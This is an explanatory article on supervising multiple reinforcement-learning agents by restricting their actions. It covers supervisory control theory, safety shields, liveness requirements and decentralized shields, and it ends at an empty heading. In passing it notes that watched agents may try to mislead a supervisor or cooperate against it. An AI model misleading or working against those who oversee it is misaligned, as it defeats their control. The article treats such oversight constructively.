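# Supervising Multiple Learning Agents by Restricting Their Actions Instead of Rewarding Them

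## Supervisors, learning agents and two ways of steering them

Restriction-based supervision controls a group of learning agents by limiting the actions open to them. A supervisor observes the situation and decides which actions each agent may take. The agents then pursue their own rewards within those limits. Reward shaping, the better-known alternative, leaves every action open and changes the rewards. Both methods apply wherever several learning agents share an environment, such as robots in a warehouse, cars on a road network or bidding programs in an online auction.

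### From one learner to a Markov game

A learning agent in this literature is nearly always a reinforcement learner, a program that improves by trial and error. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The agent observes the *state* of its environment, such as the positions of everything on a warehouse floor, and takes an *action*. The environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number. A learning algorithm uses that number to adjust the agent's *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted, so a good policy may accept a low reward now to reach a state that leads to higher rewards later.

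The standard model for several such agents in one environment is a *Markov game*, or stochastic game. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) defines it as n agents, a set of states S, a set of actions Aᵢ and a reward function Rᵢ for each agent i, a discount factor γ, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) that gives the probability of each next state s′. The actions that all agents take at one time step make up the *joint action*. Both the next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action.

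Suppose two warehouse robots are at opposite ends of an aisle that is one robot wide, and each can enter or wait. The first robot through earns 2 and the one that follows earns 1. If both wait, neither earns anything, and if both enter, they collide and lose 5 each.

| | B enters | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A enters** | −5, −5 | 2, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint choice from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. Here "A enters, B waits" is an equilibrium because A would drop from 2 to 0 by waiting, and B would drop from 1 to −5 by entering. "B enters, A waits" is another. In a third, each robot enters at random with probability 1/4. Entering and waiting then both earn 0.25 on average, so neither robot gains by switching. The robots still collide in one encounter out of sixteen, so an equilibrium is not necessarily safe or good for the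 group.

The same aisle shows why many learners are harder to predict than one. Robot A cannot see B's policy, and its chance of crashing when it enters is the probability that B enters. If B enters one time in ten, entering earns A 1.3 on average and waiting earns 0.1, so A learns to enter. If B then learns to enter half the time, entering earns A −1.5 on average and waiting earns 0.5, so A now does better by waiting, even though the state looks the same to it. Maisonhaute and colleagues call this the moving target problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy does not, which voids the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms.

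The problem gets harder as the number of agents grows. If each of N agents has ten actions, there are 10ᴺ joint actions, or ten billion for ten agents. When the agents share one reward, each also has trouble telling whether its own action or another agent's earned it. An engineer therefore cannot test each agent alone and add up the results.

### The supervisor's place in the loop

Oesterle's doctoral thesis at the University of Mannheim, *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), identifies four points at which an outside party could intervene in a Markov game. That party could change what the agents observe, what rewards they receive, which actions they can take, or how the environment responds to those actions. Oesterle considers changing observations or the environment's response somewhat artificial for real systems, which leaves rewards and actions.

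The thesis models restrictions on actions with an *action-space restricted multi-agent system*, or ARMAS. This extends a Markov game with a map for each agent from states to sets of permitted actions, and a utility function that expresses the supervisor's goal. One time step runs as follows.

1. The environment is in some state, and each agent receives its observation of it.
2. The supervisor's map takes the state and returns, for each agent, the set of actions that agent may use now. This set is the *restriction*.
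3. Each agent chooses an action from its set.
4. The environment processes the joint action, moves to the next state and pays out the rewards.

Around this runs a second, usually slower loop, in which the supervisor observes how the system is doing and may revise its map.

An agent's policy must give every forbidden action probability zero, so the agent cannot break the rule and accept a fine. The set of allowed actions must also never be empty. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) includes this condition in its definition of the game. An earlier paper by Oesterle, published under the surname Pernpeintner (2021), *Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS*, meets it by always allowing agents to do nothing. That paper compares the transition function to the laws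 of nature and the supervisor to a legislature, although the comparison with a legislature is inexact because people can break laws.

In reward shaping, the agent keeps its full set of actions, and the supervisor adds a term Fᵢ to its reward Rᵢ. In the aisle, this could be a heavier penalty for collisions. If the penalty for each robot is c, each enters with probability 2/(3 + c) in the random equilibrium. Raising c from 5 to 37 lowers that probability from 1/4 to 1/20, and collisions from one encounter in 16 to one in 400. No finite penalty eliminates collisions in this equilibrium, whereas removing "enter" from one robot's set of actions eliminates them immediately. This is a toy example, and real learners might well settle into one of the collision-free equilibria, but penalties don't guarantee that they will. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write in *Provably Safe Reinforcement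 Learning* that an agent that learns safety from its reward can still try any action during training, and that even a correctly written reward does not guarantee that the finished policy is safe.

The term "reward shaping" covers two different practices. Engineers often add rewards only to speed up learning, and then they want the problem's solution to stay the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed which additions leave the solution unchanged for a single agent, and Lu and colleagues extended the result to Markov games. In their scheme, every state s has a number Φᵢ(s), its potential for agent i. Whenever the state changes from s to s′, agent i receives an extra reward equal to the discounted gain in potential, γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s). These extra rewards leave the Nash equilibria unchanged. Any other form of added reward that depends only on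 the two states changes the equilibria in at least one game. *ARMS* (2026), a method that generates shaping rewards automatically, is also designed to keep the equilibria fixed.

To steer a group of agents away from bad equilibria, a supervisor needs reward additions that change the equilibria rather than preserve them. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys one family of these, which penalize each agent for the harm its action does to the others. Later sections compare restrictions with reward shaping that changes equilibria.

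### Masking, replacement and projection

A supervisor can enforce a restriction before or after the agent chooses, and Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods into three classes. In *masking*, the agent receives a list of permitted actions and can choose only from it. In *replacement*, the agent chooses freely, and a filter swaps any forbidden action for a permitted one before it reaches the environment. *Projection* also replaces forbidden actions after the agent chooses, but always with the closest permitted action.

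The difference affects what the agent ends up doing. A robot at the aisle might have a third action, backing away, and a policy of entering with probability 0.6, waiting with probability 0.3 and backing away with probability 0.1. The supervisor then forbids entering.

- Masking rescales what is left, so the robot waits with probability 0.75 and backs away with 0.25.
- Replacement by a random permitted action splits the blocked 0.6 evenly and gives 0.6 and 0.4.
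- Replacement by a fixed fallback, here waiting, gives 0.9 and 0.1.

Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and there is no obvious one between "wait" and "back away". It suits continuous quantities such as speed. If the robot proposes 2 metres per second and the limit is 0.5, it drives at 0.5. As a side effect, the agent tries actions at the edge of the permitted range far more often than those in the middle.

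Masking requires an agent that can take the list of permitted actions as input and choose only from it. Replacement and projection can work on an agent that has no information about the supervisor, but the environment then responds to a different action from the one the agent proposed, and the designer has to decide which of the two the agent should learn from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the part of the learner that estimates the value of actions on the action that took place. Krasowski and colleagues are less categorical, because some algorithms assume that all their experience comes from their current policy, and for these it may be better to record the proposed action. They also describe a hybrid in which the filter blocks the action and the agent receives a penalty for having proposed it, so restriction and reward shaping can be combined. ARMAS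 is a masking model, since each agent's policy takes the permitted set as an input.

### Fixed or learned, uniform or individual

A fixed restriction can still depend on the state. The rule "No robot enters an occupied aisle" forbids different actions as aisles fill and empty, but the map from states to sets of permitted actions never changes. Designers write or compute this map in advance. A *shield*, which uses a model and a safety specification to determine which actions to block, is usually a fixed restriction.

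A learned restriction comes from a map that the supervisor revises as it watches the agents. Pernpeintner tested one in a simulated smart home with seven on-off variables, where the supervisor aimed to keep the heating off whenever the window was open. The supervisor counted how often each agent had taken each action in each state, used the counts to predict the next joint action, and forbade the actions that added most to the expected cost until that cost fell below a threshold. Without the supervisor, the home had a 25% chance of being in the unwanted state. The supervisor reduced violations substantially and needed to forbid less over time. However, the threshold limits only an estimated probability, so violations can still occur, and the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the number of agents. A supervisor that learns also faces the moving target problem itself, because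 the agents keep adapting while it studies them. Oesterle does not expect the general problem of learning the best restrictions to have an efficient solution.

Restrictions also differ in whether they are the same for every agent. If a supervisor may restrict each agent individually, it can leave every agent exactly one action and so dictate the outcome. Oesterle and Sharon (2023), in *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, point out that this turns the game into an ordinary optimisation problem for the supervisor. They consider only *uniform* restrictions, which are the same for every agent, because they regard this as a requirement of fairness. However, when the two robots stand at opposite ends of the aisle, a uniform restriction that prevents a collision must forbid both from entering, so neither moves. Traffic law avoids this with rules that are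 the same for everyone but depend on where one stands, such as "whoever comes from the north waits". ARMAS has a subclass for such rules, which Oesterle calls conditional.

### Two aims, and what the supervisor does not know

Supervisors try to prevent unsafe events and, as a separate aim, to achieve a high total reward. A *safety specification* formally describes what must never happen, such as two robots occupying the same cell. Adalat and colleagues count a set of policies as safe only if every run those policies can produce satisfies the specification, so a low average rate of violations is not enough. Among the safe sets, they then look for the one with the highest total reward.

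The other aim is *social welfare*, usually the sum of all agents' utilities. No single event is forbidden in itself, but self-interested agents settle into an equilibrium that is worse for the group than some other outcome. The supervisor removes options to change that equilibrium. The standard example is a road network in which closing a road shortens journeys. Since a supervisor cannot choose which equilibrium the agents will reach, Oesterle and Sharon judge a restriction by the worst one it allows.

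Each aim has its own literature. Safe reinforcement learning goes back to the 1990s and draws on control theory and formal verification. Krasowski and colleagues screened 620 papers and found 47 whose methods give hard guarantees. Work on welfare belongs to game theory and mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs the rules of a game to produce a desired outcome. This work has relied mostly on payments. Oesterle and Sharon called the literature on improving welfare through restrictions sparse and knew of only one direct forerunner, Oesterle's earlier work with Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt.

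Meeting one aim does not show that the other has been met. If a supervisor keeps both robots out of the aisle forever, it satisfies the safety specification, but the robots deliver no parcels. Strict rules can also fail at both aims. In a simulation in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), strict governance cut welfare by 40.2% and left toxicity, the measure of risk, at 0.300, the same level as without any rules. That simulation combined several instruments, including a tax on harm, so the results cannot be attributed to limits on action alone.

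The aims also differ in how much the supervisor must know about the agents, which matters because the agents' behaviour often cannot be fully specified in advance. This can happen for three reasons. The supervisor may not know the agents' goals, and watching the agents may not reveal them because, as Pernpeintner notes, an agent may be yielding to a stronger rival or trying to mislead. The supervisor may not know how the agents learn, and so how they will respond to a new rule. Or the agents may meet a situation their designers did not foresee.

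A supervisor can ensure safety without knowing the agents' goals or learning methods if every joint action it leaves open is safe. Those unknowns matter a great deal for welfare, because the value of a restriction depends on what the agents do with the remaining options, and a supervisor that wants to raise the sum of their utilities needs to observe or estimate that sum. Unforeseen situations are a problem for both aims. A hard safety guarantee requires a model that covers everything relevant the environment can do, and Krasowski and colleagues state that the provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists.

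## What a supervisor that can only forbid actions can guarantee

In the 1980s, control engineers worked out what a supervisor can achieve if it can only forbid actions. They were thinking of factories and communication networks rather than learning programs. Ramadge and Wonham laid the foundations of *supervisory control theory* in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), and their survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) sets out its main results.

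### Events that a supervisor can and cannot stop

The theory describes a system by the sequences of events it can produce. One example in the survey is a machine that is idle, working or down. It starts a job and then either finishes or breaks down, and after a breakdown it needs a repair before it can start again. It can therefore produce "start, finish, start, break down" but not "start, repair". The set of all possible sequences, including unfinished ones, is the system's *language* L, and the machine is a *generator* of that language. The generator produces events spontaneously, and the theory works without explaining why the machine starts now rather than later.

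The supervisor can disable some events, called *controllable*, but not others, called *uncontrollable*. In a factory, for example, it can keep a machine from starting but not from breaking down. After each event, the supervisor uses the sequence of events so far to choose the set of events allowed next, which must include every uncontrollable event.

Suppose a designer writes down a set K of acceptable sequences. Let K̄ stand for all the sequences in K together with all their beginnings, and Σᵤ for the set of uncontrollable events. Then K is *controllable* if

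K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

The condition is that if an uncontrollable event can occur after an acceptable sequence, the longer sequence must also be acceptable. Ramadge and Wonham proved that, when K is non-empty and contains every beginning of its sequences, a supervisor can confine the system to exactly K if and only if K meets this condition. If the condition fails, an uncontrollable event can break the rule after some acceptable sequence. If it holds, only controllable events can lead out of K, and the supervisor can disable them.

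Rules that look sensible can fail this test. In *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022) give an example in which one robot puts items into a buffer that holds a single item, and a second robot takes them out. The first robot may deliver only when the buffer is empty, and it must deliver within five steps of picking an item up. If it picks up an item while the buffer is full, and the second robot breaks down before emptying the buffer, whether the first can deliver on time depends on when the second is repaired. The supervisor controls neither breakdowns nor repairs, so the rules are not controllable. The designer can discover this before training starts.

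### The least restrictive rule that works

When K is not controllable, the supervisor has to enforce something stricter. The best choice is the *largest controllable sublanguage* of K, which always exists because the union of controllable sets is controllable. Any beginning of a sequence in the union is also the beginning of a sequence in one of the sets, and an uncontrollable event cannot take it out of that set. The union of all controllable subsets of K is therefore the largest one, and enforcing it forbids only what a supervisor must forbid to stay within K. For the two robots, as Raman and colleagues describe it, the first robot may not pick up an item unless the buffer is already empty, so the supervisor has to intervene several steps before anything goes wrong.

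The largest controllable sublanguage can also be empty, in which case no supervisor can enforce any version of the rule. Ramadge and Wonham note that a unique best solution may not exist once the model includes communication delays or simultaneous events. The narrow aisle from the previous section shows the problem with simultaneous events. If the supervisor gives each robot its own list of permitted actions, it can safely let either A or B enter alone, but combining the two permissions allows a collision. This is a central difficulty in dividing a safety rule among several agents.

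A supervisor could satisfy many safety rules by disabling everything it can. To exclude this, the designer marks certain states as completed tasks and requires the system to be *nonblocking*, meaning that every sequence of events it can produce can still be extended to a completed task. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate both requirements with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Every door is one-way and admits only one of the two animals, and the supervisor can close any door except one that always stays open. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to where they started.

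The least restrictive supervisor lets either animal leave its room at the start. If the cat leaves first, the supervisor shuts the mouse into its room and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts in the cat and lets the mouse use the three rooms from which it can get back. The supervisor needs no information about what either animal wants. Ramadge and Wonham remark that the animals could stand for autonomous vehicles in a factory.

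Two supervisors can each be nonblocking, meaning that every task can still be completed, but the system may get stuck when both are active because one disables events that the other depends on. A designer who writes safety rules one at a time therefore has to check them together.

### Many identical agents

The number of steps needed to compute the least restrictive supervisor is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten copies of the three-state machine have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, joint states, and twenty have about 3.5 billion.

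*On Scalable Supervisory Control of Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems* (Liu, Cai and Li, 2019) avoids this growth when the agents fall into groups of identical members. The method first replaces each agent's name with its group's, so "machine 3 starts" becomes "an input machine starts". It then computes a supervisor for a small version of the system with a fixed number of agents in each group. Finally, it translates the result back, so that whatever applies to "an input machine" applies to every input machine. The size of the supervisor does not depend on the number of agents, and it does not have to be recomputed when a machine fails or the factory adds one.

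The method requires that agents share no events, that the rule not distinguish between members of a group, and that erasing the names not hide uncontrollable events that the full system can produce. Designers can check the last condition using only two agents from each group, however many the group contains. That condition can fail, for instance when the agents' first event is uncontrollable.

The method can also forbid actions that would be safe. In one example, three input machines fill a buffer with two slots and two output machines empty it. If the small version contains two input machines and one output machine, the supervisor never lets more of either kind work at once, even when that would be safe. But when any number of agents compete for a resource that only one may use at a time, Liu and colleagues obtain exactly the behaviour that the full computation would allow. Their supervisors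 apply the same rule to every member of a group and do not fix the order in which members take turns.

### Forcing events

Some later versions of the theory also let the supervisor force certain events. In Reniers and Cai's *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024), a forced event happens before anything else can. They trace the idea of forcing back to work by Golaszewski and Ramadge in 1987. The power to force an event is independent of the power to disable it. For example, an air traffic controller can order a plane to land within fifteen minutes but cannot keep it in the air forever, so landing is forcible but uncontrollable.

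A supervisor that can also force events can permit more actions, because it may be able to force an event that keeps to the rule before an uncontrollable event breaks it. Reniers and Cai study two machines in a line with room for one item between them. Either machine can break down. A supervisor that can only forbid must sometimes keep the first machine from starting, because an uncontrollable event might then cause a violation. A supervisor that can also force lets the first machine start, and makes the second machine start or undergo repair when there is a risk of a violation.

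Forbidding and forcing differ less for learning agents than for machines. A learning agent acts at every time step, so the supervisor can force an action by forbidding all the others. If waiting is always permitted, the supervisor can no longer force the agent to do anything else.

### Shields as winning strategies

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the same idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They took the shield from work on ordinary computer-controlled systems, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) dates to 2015. A shield's model of the environment can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the environment can do.

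The model and the safety specification together define a *safety game* between the learner and the environment. In the version that *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) uses, the learner's side picks an action and the environment then picks the next state from those the model allows. The learner's side wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers everything it might do, even if it isn't hostile, and its choices correspond to Ramadge and Wonham's uncontrollable events. With several agents, the learners' side picks a joint action, and *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) also builds its shields from two-player games of this kind.

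A computer solves the game by removing states.

1. Start with W₀, the set of all states that are not themselves unsafe.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead out of the current set. Formally, Wₖ₊₁ contains the states s in Wₖ that have at least one action a with Post(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ, where Post(s, a) is the set of states that may follow.
3. Repeat until a round removes nothing. The remaining set W is the *winning region*.
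4. In each state s of W, permit every action a for which Post(s, a) ⊆ W, and forbid the rest.

The procedure must stop because there are finitely many states. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) reports that the computation required is proportional to the number of states in the game, although that number grows exponentially, as described above.

### A cart in front of an obstacle

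A cart has d free cells between it and an obstacle, and its speed v is 0, 1 or 2. At each step, it may change its speed by at most 1 and then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. It crashes if the gap goes below 0.

In the state (d=0, v=2), the cart is right in front of the obstacle but has not yet crashed. It can slow only to speed 1, which takes the gap to −1, or keep its speed, which takes the gap to −2. Either action causes a crash, so the first round of the procedure removes (0, 2).

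The second round yields no further states in which every action leads to a crash or to (0, 2). A cart at speed 0 can stay where it is, and one at speed 1 can stop immediately. A cart at speed 2 with at least one free cell can slow to 1, move one cell and stop at the next step. The winning region therefore contains every state without a crash except (0, 2).

The cart may choose a new speed w only if the state it then arrives in, (d − w, w), lies in the winning region. Speed 0 is always acceptable. Speed 1 requires a gap of at least 1. Speed 2 requires a gap of at least 3, because with a gap of 2 the cart would arrive in (0, 2), which is outside the winning region. The shield is the following table of permitted new speeds.

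| Gap | Now at speed 0 | Now at speed 1 | Now at speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | none is safe |
| **1** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| **3 or more** | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The important entry is the one for (2, 1), where the shield forbids speeding up even though that action causes no immediate crash. If the cart speeds up there, it moves two cells and ends the step short of the obstacle, but it crashes on the next step whatever it does. A filter that checked only for immediate crashes would allow the cart to speed up and would then have no safe action left to permit.

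The procedure needs more rounds when the cart's top speed is higher, and each round covers one more step ahead. If the cart could reach speed 3, the first round would remove (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3). The second would remove (2, 3), because even the hardest braking would take the cart from there to (0, 2).

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a less obvious case, a tank that holds up to 100 litres of water. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting shield never lets the controller open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the tank to 99, while opening it at 94 could bring it to the limit. The 93-litre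 threshold follows from the rules and the model together, without anyone having written it into the rules.

### Why the agents' goals do not matter

Suppose the system starts in the winning region. Step 2 of the procedure ensures that every state in that region has at least one permitted action, and step 4 ensures that every permitted action keeps the system in the region, whatever the environment does. So the system is still in the region after one step and, by induction, after any number of steps. The region contains no unsafe states, so the system never reaches one.

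The argument holds however the agents choose among the permitted actions, so the supervisor can guarantee safety without knowing their goals or how they learn. They may choose at random, follow a badly designed reward or change their policies every minute. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) states formally that, under a shield, every run that any policy can produce is safe, both during learning and afterwards.

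For groups of agents, a shield removes the moving target problem, at least for safety, because whether a joint action keeps the system inside the winning region depends only on the model. If the shield covers joint actions, the agents cannot reach a forbidden state even if they cooperate against the supervisor.

The shield is also maximally permissive. It forbids an action only if the environment could respond, in a way the model allows, and move the system to a state from which no strategy can guarantee safety. Any other shield for the same model and specification must therefore forbid that action too. As Brorholt and colleagues note, the most permissive shield is unique and is the union of all shields, just as the largest controllable sublanguage is the union of all controllable sublanguages.

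A shield is maximally permissive only relative to its model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues prove maximal permissiveness by constructing an environment that fits the model and in which the forbidden action carries some risk that the learner cannot later remove. The actual environment may be less dangerous. In the tank, closing the valve at a low level might do no harm if nobody draws water for the next few seconds, but the shield must forbid it because someone could. A maximally permissive shield may still forbid the actions the agents most prefer, and the proof guarantees nothing about their rewards.

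The experiments in the 2017 paper were small, and each had a single learner. The learners were a robot moving through grids of 9 by 9 and 15 by 9 cells, a simulated car driving around a block, a program playing the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, and a controller for the water tank. Computing a shield took 2 seconds or less in the experiments for which Alshiekh and colleagues report the time. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about when to surface, and the learner's performance stayed about the same. Shielded learners also often learned faster.

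These experiments showed that the method could be put into practice, but they were an easy test. The game for the water tank had 602 states. In the larger grid, the robot had to avoid another moving agent, but that agent circled the centre of the grid, and the model of the environment was exact.

### Four premises

The proof assumes that the model and specification are correct, that the supervisor can block every dangerous action, and that the system starts in a safe state. The cart example shows what happens when each assumption fails.

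The shield's guarantee holds only while the environment fits the model. If the floor is wet and the cart slides one cell further than its speed, the model is wrong. At (3, 1) the shield permits speed 2, but the cart moves three cells and arrives in (0, 2). Alshiekh and colleagues build this limitation into the game. They count any play in which the environment does something the model excludes as a win for the learner's side, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model.

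Late information has a similar effect. Suppose the cart is travelling at speed 2 and the supervisor's reading is one step old. The reading is (4, 2) when the cart is already in (2, 2), so the shield permits another step at speed 2 and the cart ends up in (0, 2). *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* deals with shields that must work under such delays.

A designer can make the model more cautious, but the supervisor must then forbid more actions. If the model allows braking to fail at any step, any number of times, the supervisor cannot guarantee safety once the cart is moving, so the only safe policy is never to start. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) gives up the absolute guarantee and blocks only actions that are too risky compared with the safest one available.

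The specification can be wrong even if the model is right. The cart's rule requires only that the gap not go below 0, so the shield will let the cart park in front of a fire exit. The proof shows that the system obeys the rule as written, but somebody still has to judge whether the rule covers what matters.

The third premise is that the supervisor can block whatever would cause the harm. Suppose the obstacle is another vehicle that can roll towards the cart, and the cart cannot reverse. Even a parked cart can then be hit, so the procedure removes every state and no shield exists. The same can happen in a group whenever the supervisor controls only some of the agents. Brorholt and colleagues describe a line of cars in which each car's shield controls only that car. A car in the middle can keep its distance from the car in front but cannot stop the car behind from hitting it, so it has no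 shield unless the car behind can be relied on to keep its distance.

Finally, the system has to start inside the winning region. A cart already in (0, 2) when the shield turns on will crash. This matters when adding a supervisor to a running system, because the agents may already be in a lost state.

None of the four premises concerns the supervised agents' goals. The designer no longer has to predict how the agents will behave, but must describe the environment completely, including any agents outside the supervisor's control. This trade-off suits a warehouse with a known floor plan better than an open market, where it is a poor one because the environment consists largely of other people's agents.

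### Why "eventually" is harder to enforce

A cart that stays parked is safe, but designers usually also want something good to happen, such as the cart reaching the obstacle to pick up a load. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a *liveness* property. Forbidding actions is a much weaker way to enforce liveness than safety.

Alshiekh and colleagues define a safety specification as one whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. For example, nothing that happens after the cart crashes can undo the crash. The supervisor can prevent such a violation by blocking the action that would make it unavoidable. If the rule is "the cart must eventually arrive", the supervisor has no particular action to block. No single act of waiting breaks the rule, because however long the cart has waited, it could still set off at the next step.

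The argument for a least restrictive supervisor also fails for "eventually" requirements, because the union of all working supervisors may not work for them as it does for safety. Suppose the cart stands three cells from the obstacle and must eventually reach it. A supervisor that lets the cart wait for at most ten steps and then makes it drive guarantees arrival, and so does one that allows eleven steps or a thousand. But if the designer combines all these permissions, as with the union of all shields, the cart is always allowed to wait another step and may never arrive.

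A nonblocking supervisor guarantees that the cart can always still arrive, but not that it will. Liveness-preserving shields have the same limit if they only keep the system inside a winning region. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes the largest set of states from which a winning strategy exists for specifications that can include recurring goals, and its shield permits exactly the actions that stay in that set. Success therefore remains possible at every step, but an agent may keep postponing it.

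One remedy is to make an assumption about how the agents choose actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) studies tasks in which an agent must reach a goal while avoiding bad states. Under its shields, every permitted policy avoids the bad states, but only *fair* policies are sure to reach the goal. Roughly, a fair policy eventually takes any action that is available again and again. Learners that keep exploring at random are fair, but a learner that has settled on waiting is not. The guarantee of reaching the goal therefore depends on how the agents choose actions, which the supervisor did not need to know to guarantee safety.

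The other remedy is to set a deadline. *Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (Oura, Ushio and Sakakibara, 2021) uses a counter to translate requirements that include "eventually" into safety conditions. The translation marks certain states as signs of failure to make progress and rejects any run that visits them more than K times. A violation then happens at a definite step, and the supervisor can work backwards from it as before.

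For the cart, the designer could replace "eventually" with "within ten steps". A cart that stands still three cells away needs three steps to arrive, because the shield does not let it reach speed 2 on the way. It may therefore wait seven times before the supervisor forbids waiting at the eighth step. A longer deadline K gives the agents more freedom, but the supervisor has to track more states. The supervisor must also be able to guarantee the deadline. If a vehicle outside the supervisor's control can block the aisle indefinitely, the supervisor cannot guarantee any deadline, and the procedure removes every state from which the cart still has to cross the aisle.

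## Dividing one safety rule among many agents

Each shield in the previous section is a single component that reads the whole state and checks joint actions. For a large group of agents, such a *central shield* takes too long to compute and needs constant communication. Several methods divide the work among smaller shields, but most fix only one of these problems, and they usually forbid some safe behaviour that a central shield would allow.

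### Size and communication

The time needed to compute a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute one for a line of three cars, only two of which the supervisor controlled. They stopped after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the work done. After they cut the largest permitted gap between cars from 200 metres to 50, the computation took 78 minutes. In the grid worlds of *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the central computation failed for more than two agents.

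*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives two reasons why a central shield needs communication. First, the safety of an agent's action may depend on what the others choose at the same moment. If an even number of agents must take a certain action, no agent can tell on its own whether to take it. Second, a shield often has to track past events that only some agents can observe. In the paper's example, several agents each control a water valve and see only how much water flows through each valve. When no water flows through a valve, another agent may have closed it, or it may be open with no water arriving. The agents can therefore lose track of their common shield's state.

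### A promise that restores a lost option

Adalat and colleagues give an example with two agents that each have their own action mask and cannot communicate. Each agent plays 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. The best outcome for the team is (1, 0), where agent 1 plays 1 and agent 2 plays 0. The narrow aisle from earlier sections has the same structure if 1 stands for entering and 0 for waiting.

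Each agent may pick any action on its own mask, so the two masks together permit every combination of those actions, which is the Cartesian product R₁ × R₂. A cautious designer permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. Action 1 fails this test for both agents, so each mask shrinks to {0}. The team can then play only (0, 0), even though its best option is also safe.

Now suppose agent 2 promises always to play 0. Agent 1 can then safely play either action, so its mask grows to {0, 1}. The team can again reach (1, 0) as well as (0, 0), and the unsafe pair is still impossible. The promise is enforced by removing 1 from agent 2's mask, so it holds whatever agent 2's objective is and whatever it has learned, as long as it applies the mask.

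The team loses the safe pair (0, 1), because masks that permit both (1, 0) and (0, 1) also permit (1, 1), as in the aisle. The loss grows with the number of agents. If at most one of ten agents may play 1 at a time, there are 11 safe joint actions, but separate masks can permit only two of them at once.

### Dividing the map

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* presents a central shield and an alternative called *factored shielding*. The central shield replaces an unsafe joint action with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible. The agents whose actions it changes receive a penalty. Factored shielding divides the map into blocks, each with its own shield that controls whichever agents are in that block.

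An agent needs permission from both shields to cross into another block. If the shield on the far side blocks the move, the agent stays where it is, so the shield on the near side cannot let another agent into its cell until it has left. Factored shields give an absolute guarantee of safety, provided the model is right, but agents can lose time at the borders.

The first experiments used four grid maps with two robots each. The robots learned using CQ-learning, in which agents consider each other only where conflicts have arisen. The table gives averages after 1,000 training episodes. Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions.

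| Map | Fewest possible steps | Steps without shield | Collisions without shield | Steps with central shield | Steps with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ISR** | 5 | 8.66 | 0.40 | 7.03 | 7.31 |
| **Pentagon** | 10 | 10.96 | 0.20 | 12.08 | 13.20 |
| **MIT** | 18 | 42.93 | 0.90 | 28.38 | 29.96 |
| **SUNY** | 10 | 13.97 | 0.30 | 11.97 | 14.02 |

The central shield gave better results than unshielded learning on three of the four maps. Agents with factored shields took more steps than agents with the central shield on every map, and on the MIT map they earned about half as much reward (37.96 against 73.94). Raising the penalty for collisions was not a good substitute for a shield, because simpler learners that ignored each other still collided, and on two maps they stopped trying to reach their targets.

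Factored shields also worked with four agents, which were too many for the central computation. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one navigation task and about 14,400 times in another. Shielded agents never collided, but they earned less reward than the unshielded agents in the second task. Computing the shields took less than two minutes in every experiment.

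The designers drew the blocks by hand, and the shields still have to coordinate whenever an agent crosses a border. Brorholt and colleagues add that the method saves little computation unless very few agents interact. It would therefore help little in a warehouse where robots crowd around one packing station.

### Shields that merge and split

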